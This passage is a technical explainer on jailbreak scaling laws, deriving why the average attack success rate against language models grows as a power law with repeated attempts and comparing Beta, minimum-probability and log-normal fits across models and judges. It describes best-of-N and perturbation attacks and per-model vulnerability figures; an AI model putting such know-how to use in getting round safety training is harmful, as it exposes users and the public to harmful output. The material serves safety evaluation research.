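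In *Activation-Guided Local Editing for Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025), specific requests succeeded about twice as often as vague ones on nearly all models. Success rates also varied widely between harm categories, but non-refusal rates did not, so much of the variation in success must come from the content of the answers. A vague request can easily get a vague answer, which a judge may mark as a failure even though the model didn't refuse.

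### What the model knows

Whether a model's knowledge affects *p* depends on what counts as success. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range of definitions, from any response that isn't a refusal to one that is correct, complete and usable. Under the strict definition,

p = (chance that the model doesn't refuse) × (chance that the answer is correct and usable, given that it doesn't refuse).

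A model that refuses a prompt half the time and gets one in 50 of its answers right has a *p* of 0.01. A model that refuses 99% of the time and is right whenever it answers has the same *p*. Both results put the prompt towards the hard-prompt tail, but only the second reflects effective safety training.

A model's poor understanding of a language can also look like a difference in safety. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The models refused only 9% of hateful and abusive prompts in Yoruba, which the study attributes to weak comprehension of the language. This low refusal rate therefore doesn't imply that the models often gave harmful answers.

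Researchers have tested the second factor in the formula mostly on harmless subjects whose answers they can check. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions about topics such as mathematics and biology, then used jailbreaks to get answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for the more capable Opus 4.6. Losses were smaller on recalling knowledge than on reasoning.

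Both experiments measure how much a jailbreak degrades answers. They don't test whether gaps in a model's knowledge explain why one harmful prompt has a lower *p* than another, but they suggest that the second factor rises as models become more capable. If so, *p* under a strict judge could increase even if the model refuses just as often.

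## Why average success rises as a power law

On a single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate over many prompts improves far more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found this with jailbreaks. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had found it earlier, in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), when they gave models up to 10,000 tries at each of a set of mathematics and coding problems. In both cases the average roughly followed a power law. In February 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues asked why the average doesn't approach 100% exponentially when success on every prompt does.

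Suppose half of the requests in an evaluation have failed on all 100 attempts. If that share had been falling exponentially from the start, only 0.1% of the requests would still be unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts, compared with about 25% under a power law with exponent 0.3.

Both groups fitted their curves to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, −log(ASR@k), and found that it was close to a·k^(−b) for some constants *a* and *b*. When ASR@k is near 100%, −log(ASR@k) is almost equal to 1 − ASR@k, the "unbroken share", which is the expected share of prompts on which all *k* attempts fail. At an ASR of 95%, for example, the two are 0.051 and 0.05. The explanation is easier to follow in terms of the unbroken share.

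### How exponentials add up to a power law

Prompts with different values of *p* drop out of the unbroken share at different times. Take a population in which 60% of prompts have p = 0.1, 24% have p = 0.01, 9.6% have p = 0.001, and so on, each group being 40% as large as the one before and ten times as hard. The table shows what percentage of all prompts is still unbroken in each group:

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | All harder groups | Total unbroken |
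|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 22% | 9.5% | 6.4% | 59% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 8.8% | 8.7% | 6.4% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

In each of the three groups with a single value of *p*, the unbroken share falls exponentially. But with each tenfold increase in the number of attempts *k*, nearly all the prompts in one more group are broken while the much harder groups hardly change, and the total unbroken share drops to about 40% of its previous value. A quantity that falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in *k* follows a power law. Here the exponent is about 0.4, because 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4.

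The exponent depends on how quickly the groups shrink as they get harder. If each group were a tenth the size of the one before, the total would fall tenfold with every tenfold increase in attempts, and the exponent would be 1.

### The derivation

The same argument works when *p* varies continuously. Let f(p) be the density of *p* across prompts. The unbroken share is the average of (1 − p)^k:

1 − ASR@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

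Now suppose that f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) near p = 0, where *b* is the tail exponent. Three steps give the power law:

1. Replace (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is nearly the same when *p* is small. The match is worse for larger *p*, but by then both are tiny. For k = 100 and p = 0.1, they are 0.00003 and 0.00005.
2. Replace f(p) with C·p^(b−1). When *k* is large, e^(−kp) is negligible except near p = 0, so the shape of the density elsewhere makes no difference. For the same reason, we can extend the integral from 1 to infinity.
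3. Substitute u = kp. Then p^(b−1) becomes u^(b−1)·k^(1−b), and dp becomes du/k. The powers of *k* combine into k^(−b), which comes out of the integral.

The result is

1 − ASR@k ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = **C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)**

where *u* runs from 0 to infinity. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For a given *b* it is just a constant, such as Γ(0.4) ≈ 2.22. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses the same substitution to reach this result in two lines.

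The uniform distribution is a simple test of the formula. If *p* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, C and *b* are both 1 and the formula gives 1/k. The exact answer is 1/(k + 1), so 1% of prompts are unbroken after 99 attempts.

This 1% consists almost entirely of prompts with a very low *p*. If the hardest 5% of prompts were removed, leaving *p* uniform between 0.05 and 1, the unbroken share after 99 attempts would be about 0.006%. It would keep falling slightly faster than an exponential, instead of following a power law.

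### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the connection holds in both directions:

- **Sufficiency.** If f(p) equals C·p^(b−1) near zero, plus an error that shrinks as a higher power of *p*, then −log(ASR@k) approaches C·Γ(b)·k^(−b) as *k* grows.
- **Necessity.** If −log(ASR@k) approaches A·k^(−b) for some constant A, and f(p) is reasonably well behaved, then f(p) must approach (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) as *p* goes to zero.

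For the second theorem, "well behaved" means that no group of prompts has a *p* of exactly 0, and that the density is continuous near zero without wild oscillations. The theorem needs a condition like this because averaging hides fine detail in the distribution of *p*. The population in the first table has only isolated values of *p*, so it has no density, but its unbroken share stays within about 3% of a power law at large *k*. A density with a narrow spike at each of those values would give almost the same curve.

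The condition matters less for the share of prompts below some small value *x* than for the density at each point. A classical result about integrals of this type shows that this share approaches (A/Γ(b + 1))·x^b, even if the density oscillates. So an exact power law implies a hard-prompt tail of a definite thickness, but the density in that tail need not be smooth.

Some distributions of *p* don't produce a power law. If all prompts have the same *p*, or if *p* never falls below some positive minimum, the unbroken share falls at least exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that if *p* can be arbitrarily small but its density vanishes extremely fast near zero, like e^(−1/p), the unbroken share falls faster than any power of *k*. A log-normal distribution, which Biroli prefers, gives an approximate power law whose exponent slowly rises with *k*.

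### Which prompts still matter after *k* attempts

A prompt survives *k* attempts with probability of about e^(−kp), so what matters is how *p* compares with 1/k:

| *p* | Chance of surviving *k* attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 90% |
| 1/k | 37% |
| 5/k | 0.7% |
| 10/k | 0.005% |

After 1,000 attempts, almost all prompts with *p* well above 1 in 1,000 have succeeded at least once and can't raise ASR@k any further. Nearly all of the remaining increase must come from prompts with *p* around 1 in 1,000 or lower. For a tail exponent of 0.4, about 88% of the prompts that have not yet succeeded have *p* below 1/k, and 99% have *p* below 3/k.

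The share of all prompts still unbroken after *k* attempts is roughly the share with *p* below 1/k. The unbroken share is C·Γ(b)·k^(−b), and the share with *p* below 1/k is (C/b)·k^(−b). Dividing the first by the second gives Γ(b + 1), which lies between 0.89 and 1 whenever *b* is between 0 and 1.

After k attempts, the surviving prompts have an average *p* of about b/k, so the next attempt breaks about that fraction of them. If the prompts were identical, this fraction would stay constant and the number of survivors would decline exponentially. When prompts differ, the easy ones break first, so the average *p* of those that remain keeps falling.

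With b = 0.4, doubling the number of attempts breaks about 24% of the prompts that are still unbroken, however many attempts came before. By contrast, going from 1,000 to 2,000 attempts on a still-unbroken prompt known to have p = 0.001 has a 63% chance of breaking it.

### The Beta(0.4, 4) example

The Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 has a mean of 9.1%. For a Beta distribution we can find the unbroken share exactly:

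1 − ASR@k = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + k)/Γ(α + β + k)]

For large *k*, the second factor is close to k^(−α). Here the first factor is 1.69, so the power-law approximation is 1.69·k^(−0.4). The table compares it with the exact value, and with a population in which every prompt has p = 9.1%:

| Attempts | Unbroken if every p = 9.1% | Unbroken under Beta(0.4, 4) | Power-law approximation | Average *p* of unbroken prompts (Beta) |
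|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% | 169% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 39% | 59% | 67% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.007% | 26.4% | 26.8% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 10.6% | 10.7% | 0.040% |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.0040% |

Both populations have the same success rate on the first attempt. After 100 attempts, more than a quarter of prompts would remain unbroken under the Beta distribution, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 if all prompts were equally easy to break.

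The approximation is meaningless at one attempt, where it gives a share above 100%, but is nearly exact by 100. Estimating *b* by fitting a line to −log(ASR@k) can therefore give too high a value when the fit uses small numbers of attempts. In this example the true exponent is 0.4, but the estimate would be 0.47 from the slope between 10 and 100 attempts and 0.41 from the slope between 1,000 and 10,000.

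Multiplying a Beta density by (1 − p)^k, the probability that *k* attempts all fail, and renormalizing gives another Beta density with β larger by *k*. Prompts on which the first *k* attempts all fail therefore have an average *p* of 0.4/(4.4 + k), which is the value in the last column. After 1,000 failures on a prompt drawn from this population, the next attempt should succeed about once in 2,500 times, compared with once in 11 for the first attempt.

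### Earlier versions of the idea

*Optimal approximations of power-laws with exponentials* (Bochud and Challet, 2006) gives a method for approximating a power law with any exponent by a weighted sum of exponentials.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, used the same kind of sum to explain why machine-learning error often falls as a power of the amount of training data. In his model, a learner memorizes the label of every word it sees and makes mistakes only on words it hasn't seen. A word that makes up a fraction θ of the text is still new after *n* examples with probability (1 − θ)^n, so the expected error is the sum of θ(1 − θ)^n over all words. Most of this error comes from words whose frequency is near 1/n, just as most of the unbroken share comes from prompts with *p* around 1/k or below.

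Hutter finds that the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)) when the frequency of the *i*-th most common word is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), a pattern known as Zipf's law. With α = 1, for example, the error falls as one over the square root of *n*. The theorem on sufficiency gives the same exponent, because the frequency of a word picked at random from such a text has a density that behaves like θ^(b−1) near zero, with b = α/(1 + α).

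*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) is the closest earlier work, and appeared four months before the work of Schaeffer and colleagues. Levi assumes that the chance of failure on a problem follows a Beta distribution, and derives a power law in the number of attempts. He fits this to several of the mathematics and coding curves from Brown and colleagues and gets a tail exponent of about 0.35.

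Levi also fits the curves well with a second model, in which all problems are equally hard but attempts on the same problem are correlated, so each new attempt adds less than the one before. Because both models fit the average curves, we need results for individual prompts to determine whether prompts differ or repeated attempts are partly redundant.

### The evidence

Schaeffer and colleagues had such results from two sources. Brown and colleagues had Pythia, a family of small open models, make 10,000 independent attempts at each of 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Hughes and colleagues tested frontier models of 2024 on 159 requests from HarmBench.

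On each problem or request, −log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*, as the theory predicts. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because the estimates come from a standard formula that averages over all ways of choosing *k* attempts from those made, ignoring their order. When *k* is much smaller than the total number of attempts, the formula gives a nearly exponential curve for any problem with some successes, even if the attempts weren't independent.

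The histograms of *p* show that problems and requests differed widely, with many values near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted them with a Kumaraswamy distribution, which resembles the Beta and also behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. Ordinary Beta and Kumaraswamy distributions extend to 1, but in most cases the highest *p* was only around 0.01 or 0.1, so they had to add a third parameter for the largest possible value.

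Under the theory, the exponent of the fitted distribution should match that of the average curve. The two agreed closely for the Pythia models and less closely for the jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the weaker match for the jailbreaks comes from how Hughes and colleagues collected their data. Hughes and colleagues drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped working on a request after an attempt succeeded or after 10,000 attempts, so many requests have very few recorded successes from which to estimate *p*. Both exponents also come from the same data, so their agreement is a check of consistency rather than a prediction. Schaeffer and colleagues also use the fitted distribution for forecasting.

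The table lists the fitted exponents for text jailbreaks, with the success rates that each fitted curve implies:

| Model | Exponent *b* | Implied ASR@1 | Implied ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 2.6% | 96% |
| Claude Opus | 0.448 | 7.2% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 2.6% | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 3.2% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.303 | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 0.2% | 55% |

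GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini look equally vulnerable on the first attempt, but attack success rises faster on GPT-4o mini with repeated attempts. The exponent b also determines how many more attempts an attacker needs to break nearly every request. Once success is close to 100%, cutting the share of requests still unbroken tenfold takes 10^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is about 110 times for GPT-4o mini and about 8,000 times for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

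These figures assume that the fitted curves continue unchanged, which is uncertain. The theorems describe what happens as *k* grows without limit, but on the fitted curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 45% of requests are still unbroken after 10,000 attempts. As in the Beta example, the slope over the observed range may differ from the true tail exponent. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed number of attempts per prompt can't fully determine the distribution near zero.

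For the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, the fitted curve implies success rates of 0.14% after one attempt and 61% after 10,000. Brown and colleagues measured 0.27% and 57%. The curve captures this roughly 200-fold rise fairly well, but its value for one attempt is about half the measured rate. Any correct final answer counted as a success, so some successes may have been lucky guesses.

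Across the Pythia family, the exponent rises steadily with size, from 0.194 for the smallest model in the fits to 0.370 for the largest. On these problems, larger models therefore have a thinner hard tail and a higher first-attempt success rate. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies the related effect of training on the tail in a simplified linear model.

### When the power law fails

Llama 3 8B is the only jailbroken model whose average success did not follow a power law. Its curves for individual requests were exponential, like those for other models, but every request succeeded within the permitted attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this left no requests near p = 0 to slow the rise in average success.

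This exception supports the theory, because the model without a power law is also the one whose histogram has no hard tail. But Llama 3 8B may not be fundamentally different from the other models. If every request in a finite set has *p* above zero, the unbroken share must fall exponentially once *k* is well above 1/*p* for the hardest request. Hutter notes that his sums behave the same way when they have finitely many terms.

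How soon this happens depends on both the model and the number of requests. In a sample of 159 requests from the Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, the hardest would typically have a *p* of around 1 in 1.6 million, so the power law would persist far beyond 10,000 attempts. With a smaller sample, it would end sooner. Biroli suggests that the limited number of prompts could explain a switch from a power law to exponential behaviour that other researchers have reported.

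The opposite failure occurs when every *p* is too small for the available attempts. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Brown and colleagues found that none of the Pythia models solved any problem in 10,000 tries. Their success curves are flat at zero, so problems with a tiny *p* can't be distinguished from problems the models can never solve. Other exceptions are less extreme, such as Llama 3 8B's success curve on a set of formal mathematics problems, which departed visibly from the fitted form.

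The theory explains how a power law in *k* follows from a power law in *p*, but not why *p* is distributed that way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that people who build benchmarks deliberately include problems with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to write about a clean power law than an irregular curve. If benchmark design is the main reason, the exponent depends on the requests as well as the model, so the same model could have a different exponent, or no power law at all, on a different set of requests.

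## Which distribution fits the data

The power law follows if the density of *p* behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, but nobody can observe the density there directly. With 10,000 attempts per prompt, a *p* of one in a million usually looks the same as a *p* of one in a billion. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore count the prompts whose *p* is too small to measure and fit a distribution that puts the same share of prompts in that range. How those prompts are spread within the range then depends on the formula they chose.

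Researchers have proposed three formulas, which can look alike over most prompts but give different predictions for large *k*. A convenient way to compare them is by the local exponent, which is how steeply the unbroken share falls at a given *k* when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. With a local exponent of 0.4, making 10% more attempts cuts the unbroken share by about 4%.

| Distribution of *p* | Unbroken share at large *k* | Local exponent |
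|---|---|---|
| Beta | proportional to k^(−α) | settles at α |
| Minimum *p* above zero | proportional to k^(−ν)·e^(−μk) | ν + μk |
| Log-normal | falls faster than any power of *k* but slower than any exponential | keeps rising, roughly with log k |

Feng and colleagues chose the Beta distribution partly because it remains a Beta when updated on the results of some attempts, which makes the calculations easy. They warn that the fitted values describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge, and may change if any of these do. The exponent is "fixed" only in that it doesn't depend on *k*.

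### A minimum success probability

In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) allow for the possibility that every prompt has at least some minimum chance of success, p_min. The safest prompts then get a safe response with probability 1 − p_min, which Halder and colleagues write as e^(−μ). When p_min is small, μ is almost equal to p_min.

They assume that prompts thin out in a regular way towards this limit. For small ε, the share of prompts whose chance of a safe response is within a fraction ε of the maximum is about c·ε^ν, where *c* and ν are constants. If μ = 0, this is the ordinary hard-prompt tail, and ν is the tail exponent *b*. Their theorem is that, as *k* grows,

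1 − ASR@k ≈ c·Γ(ν + 1)·k^(−ν)·e^(−μk)

The proof adds one step to the earlier derivation. A prompt at distance ε from the limit gives a safe response with probability e^(−μ)·(1 − ε), so all *k* responses are safe with probability e^(−μk)·(1 − ε)^k. The first factor is the same for every prompt, so it can be taken outside the average over prompts, and averaging the second factor gives the power law.

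If p_min is 0.001, the exponential factor is 0.90 after 100 attempts, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.00005 after 10,000. The curve therefore looks like a power law until *k* approaches 1/p_min, and then drops steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived one such case. When the density is proportional to 1/p above a positive minimum, the unbroken share falls as (1 − p_min)^k/k.

Halder and colleagues report both kinds of curve. They repeatedly sampled responses from Llama and OLMo models and used a Mistral model to judge them. Without a jailbreak, the unbroken share followed a power law. When an automated attack added text to each request, the curve also had the exponential factor. But even under attack, the curve for a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law, while the Llama-3.2-3B curve clearly departed from one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports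 similar trends for models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods, and requests from AdvBench and HarmBench.

One explanation of how an attack could create a minimum *p* uses a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet with many stable arrangements. Each arrangement represents a response, and some groups of arrangements count as unsafe. The added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the system towards the unsafe groups. A weak field leaves some prompts almost perfectly safe, which produces a power law. A strong field gives even the safest prompts a minimum chance of an unsafe response, which produces the exponential factor. The theorem doesn't depend on this model, and any other source of a minimum *p* would produce the same curve.

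### Why *p* might be log-normal

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. This tends to happen when many independent influences each multiply the quantity by some factor. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms approximately follows a bell curve.

Suppose a request starts with *p* = 0.5, and ten features of its topic and wording each have an even chance of being present. Each feature that is present divides *p* by three. A typical request has five of them and a *p* of about 0.002. For *p* to be as low as 0.00001, all ten must be present, which happens for only one request in 1,024. Very low values require almost every influence on *p* to lower it, so they are rarer than a power law would predict.

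The table compares the Beta distribution used as an example in earlier sections with a log-normal that Biroli fitted to attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| *p* below | Share of requests, Beta(0.4, 4) | Share of requests, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30% | 45% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 7.7% |
| 0.0001 | 4.8% | 0.31% |
| 0.00001 | 1.9% | 0.003% |

Each value in the Beta column is about 40% of the one above it. In the log-normal column, the share falls by a factor of 6, then 25, then about 120. The local exponent keeps rising because, as *k* grows, the requests that remain unbroken come from a part of the distribution that thins out faster and faster.

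Having many influences on *p* makes a log-normal plausible but doesn't guarantee one, because the influences may not be independent and a few large ones could dominate. A log-normal also gives some probability to values above 1, so Biroli caps *p* at 1. The cap changes ASR@k by at most 1.2 percentage points in his fits.

### Biroli's experiments

Biroli's model treats a harmful response as an escape over a barrier. A perturbed version of a request gets a harmful response with probability e^−(A + B/T), where *T* is the sampling temperature, *A* is a baseline barrier that depends only on the request, and *B* is a random amount that depends on the perturbation. Five parameters describe how the barriers vary across requests and versions. If *p* is a request's probability of a harmful response averaged over its versions, then its overall barrier, −log *p*, is approximately normally distributed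 across requests, so *p* is approximately log-normal.

Biroli assumes the bell curve for *A* and then checks it against the data. He tests the rest of the model separately. For 100 requests, he used results at temperature 1 to predict success at four other temperatures. The error was at most about a quarter of that from a simpler formula, which divides the whole barrier by *T*. This supports the split between *A* and *B*, but it is little evidence of how the barrier varies across requests.

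He fitted the statistical model to results from five open language models with 3 billion to 9 billion parameters. He also ran a much longer test on two of them, the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, using 400 AdvBench requests. He made 10,000 perturbed versions of each request and collected one response to each version. To perturb a request, he added random noise to the numbers that represent it inside the language model, which required access to the model's weights.

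On the 3-billion model, the local exponent rose from 0.1 after two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Part of that range is hard to interpret because few requests were still unbroken. The 7-billion model is a cleaner case, since no single request accounted for more than half of the unbroken share until after 5,000 attempts. The table gives its local exponent according to two automated judges, Granite Guardian and the stricter HarmBench classifier:

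| Attempts | Granite | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Neither column levels off. A Beta distribution can also produce an exponent that changes at small *k*, but with α well below 1 the exponent should level off much sooner than this.

Biroli then fitted both distributions to results from up to 100 versions per request and used them to predict the unbroken share in the longer run. He measured the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 0.3 means that the prediction is off by a factor of about two:

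| Model | Judge | Error, log-normal | Error, Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Both must agree | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both must agree | 0.02 | 0.15 |

With the Granite judge, the log-normal was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta. The extra parameters in Biroli's model probably don't explain the difference. When each version gets only one response, the curve depends almost entirely on the mean and spread of the overall barrier, so both distributions effectively have two parameters.

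The result for the 3-billion model with Granite is weaker than it looks, because the two distributions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. Their accuracy diverged only once the share of unbroken requests was below 0.1%, which is less than half a request out of 400. On the 7-billion model, it diverged within a few hundred attempts, while many requests were still unbroken.

The log-normal also predicted held-out requests better than the Beta did. Biroli fitted both distributions to a random half of the requests and predicted the other half, repeating this 20 times. On the 7-billion-parameter model with Granite, the average error was 0.10 for the log-normal and 0.23 for the Beta.

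### Why a finite set turns exponential

In any finite set of requests with *p* above zero, the unbroken share eventually falls exponentially. Biroli argues that this could explain the exponential drop Halder and colleagues found, even if there is no minimum *p* in the wider population. With *m* requests, the unbroken share after *k* attempts is the average of *m* terms, (1 − pᵢ)^k. The term for the request with the lowest *p* falls most slowly, so after enough attempts it exceeds the sum of the others. The unbroken share is then close to (1 − p_min)^k/m, where p_min here means the lowest *p* in the set.

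Suppose the two hardest requests have *p* of 0.001 and 0.002. After 1,000 attempts, their chances of remaining unbroken are 37% and 14%, so both still add noticeably to the expected number of unbroken requests. After 5,000 attempts, the chances are 0.7% and 0.005%, and the harder request accounts for more than 99% of that number.

If this explanation is right, the exponential drop should come later in a larger set. Biroli tested this by drawing 300 random subsets at each of several sizes from his 400 requests. Each subset followed the log-normal curve until its hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. For the full set, it happened after roughly 100 attempts on the 3-billion model with the Granite judge. With the HarmBench judge, it had not happened by 10,000 attempts, and the fitted curve suggests it would happen at around 20,000.

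The argument can also account for the pattern across attacks and models. A stronger attack raises *p* on every request, including the hardest, so the exponential drop comes at a smaller *k*. Requests are harder to jailbreak on a safer model, so its drop may come beyond the largest *k* tested. Both effects match what Halder and colleagues observed, and both would occur even if the population had no minimum *p*.

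### What remains unsettled

The subset test shows that a finite set can produce the exponential drop, but not that it did so in the other experiments. Biroli used random perturbations, whereas Halder and colleagues added text designed to break the model. Repeating the subset test on their data would be more decisive. As requests are added, the start of the drop should eventually stop moving if the population has a minimum *p*, and keep moving if it doesn't.

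The judge can also create a minimum *p*. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses will record a *p* of at least 0.01 for every request, which is enough to produce the exponential factor. In Biroli's data, a hand audit found that nearly all the successes Granite recorded on the 20 hardest requests for the 3-billion-parameter model were mistakes. The exponential factor's early takeover in that case is therefore due more to the judge than to the model. The stricter labels are more informative, and the log-normal fits them better than the Beta on both models.

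The evidence against a fixed exponent is also narrow. The two models with long runs are small and from the same family. Biroli didn't test frontier models, citing the cost and the providers' terms of service. He tried the kind of random changes to letters that Hughes and colleagues used, and the bell curves still fitted, but only with 100 requests and 100 versions of each. The log-normal's advantage at 10,000 attempts is therefore untested on the kind of attack that first produced the power law.

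The main results also rest on AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates, so 400 requests provide less information about the tail than 400 distinct ones would. A smaller test used 200 HarmBench requests and 1,950 further versions of each. With Granite, the log-normal's error was 0.11, against 0.19 for the Beta. With the stricter labels, at least 86 of the 200 requests never succeeded, and the two distributions predicted the results about equally well.

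Both the attack and the model affect how fast the exponent rises. For the log-normal, the local exponent at large *k* is roughly log *k* divided by the square of the spread in −log p. When Biroli increased the noise on the 3-billion model from its lowest to its highest level, that spread fell from 1.60 to 0.55. Part of the steep rise he found on that model therefore comes from the noise level he chose.

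The Beta can still be useful when the exponent rises. Feng and colleagues used it in their estimator, SABER, to predict success at 1,000 attempts from 100 with small errors, and over a tenfold range a slowly rising exponent is hard to tell from a constant one. Extrapolating a hundredfold is riskier, and a fixed exponent clearly fits the two Qwen models poorly over that range. For frontier models, the power-law fits of Schaeffer and colleagues remain the main evidence, but their data are too sparse near zero to rule out a log-normal.

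### When a wide spread of difficulty helps the defender

Biroli finds that whether a developer should want every request to be equally hard to jailbreak depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. The table compares two log-normal populations in which the median request has *p* = 0.01. About two-thirds of requests have a *p* between 0.006 and 0.016 in the narrow population, and between 0.001 and 0.07 in the wide one. The standard deviations of −log *p* are 0.5 and 2, close to the fitted values for the two Qwen models.

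| Attempts | ASR@k, narrow spread | ASR@k, wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 23% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 89% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 98.9% |

With few attempts, the wide population is less safe because its easiest requests often succeed. After about 100 attempts, the narrow population is less safe. By 1,000 attempts, almost every request in the narrow population has been broken, while about one in nine in the wide population has not.

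This comparison holds the median *p* constant, so the wide population has a higher average. If the averages were equal, the wide population would have the lower ASR@k, as in the earlier examples. Biroli's result concerns a trade in which some requests become easier to jailbreak and others harder. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on which requests become easier, since ASR@k counts a request for an insulting joke the same as a request for help with a weapon.

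### Can a prompt have a *p* of exactly zero?

A language model that samples from all its possible tokens gives every response a nonzero probability, so *p* is above zero if at least one response of the permitted length would count as harmful. But *p* can be exactly zero if the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, always picks the most likely token, or uses a separate filter that blocks every harmful answer. Biroli didn't discard unlikely tokens, so a *p* of exactly zero is implausible in principle in his experiments, though many values could be too small to matter.

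No number of failed attempts can show that *p* is zero. If a prompt has failed *k* times in a row, the 95% upper limit on its *p* is about 3/k, because a prompt with that *p* would fail every time in only 5% of such runs. After 10,000 failures the limit is 0.0003. Biroli therefore puts a lower bound on the barrier of a request with no successes, instead of dropping the request or setting its *p* to zero. Dropping these requests makes a model look easier to break. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowers the average barrier from 2.75 to 2.05, which roughly doubles the typical *p*.

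The shape of the average curve is better evidence than any single prompt. If a sizeable share of requests had a *p* of zero, the fraction still unbroken would level off at that share and the local exponent would fall towards zero. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the exponent was still rising at 3,000 attempts.

The data can be explained without a separate group of unbreakable requests. When both judges had to agree, 43 of the 400 requests had no successes in 10,000 attempts on the 7-billion model, and 39 had none on the 3-billion model. Log-normals with Biroli's fitted means and spreads imply about 47 and 45, even though they give every request a nonzero chance of success. A small unbreakable group is still possible, since chance alone would typically shift these counts by about six.

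More sensitive methods can lower the limit. The importance-sampling estimates of Angell and colleagues include requests with a *p* below one in a million, for which 10,000 ordinary samples would include no successes about 99% of the time. An attacker with 10,000 attempts could treat such requests as unbreakable, but a developer might not be able to, because models can receive billions of queries a day, as Angell and colleagues point out.

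## Average, worst-case and aggregate risk compared

Take a set of 1,000 prompts and two invented models. On model A, every prompt has p = 1%. On model B, ten prompts have p = 90.1% and the other 990 have p = 0.1%. The average is 1% on both, so an evaluator who sends each prompt once should expect about ten successes on either model. Repeated attempts separate them:

| Attempts per prompt | ASR@k, model A | ASR@k, model B |
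|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Ten prompts produce 90% of Model B's expected violations. Anyone who finds one of them will get a harmful answer nine times out of ten, even though Model B looks much safer in this table. Which model is more dangerous depends on who sends the prompts and what they know.

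### Differences between prompts lower ASR@k

For a given average *p*, differences between prompts can only lower ASR@k. To prove this, let g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k be the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, and let p̄ be the average *p*.

1. The slope of g is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which falls as *p* rises if *k* is at least 2. The curve therefore bends downwards and never rises above any of its tangent lines.
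2. For the tangent at p̄, this means that g(p) ≤ g(p̄) + g′(p̄)·(p − p̄) for every *p* between 0 and 1.
3. Now average both sides over the prompts. The differences p − p̄ average to zero, which leaves **ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k**.

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and the two sides are equal only if k = 1 or every prompt has the same *p*. For example, with 100 attempts, raising a prompt's *p* from 1% to 2% increases its chance of succeeding at least once by 23 percentage points, but lowering *p* from 1% to 0 reduces that chance by 63 points.

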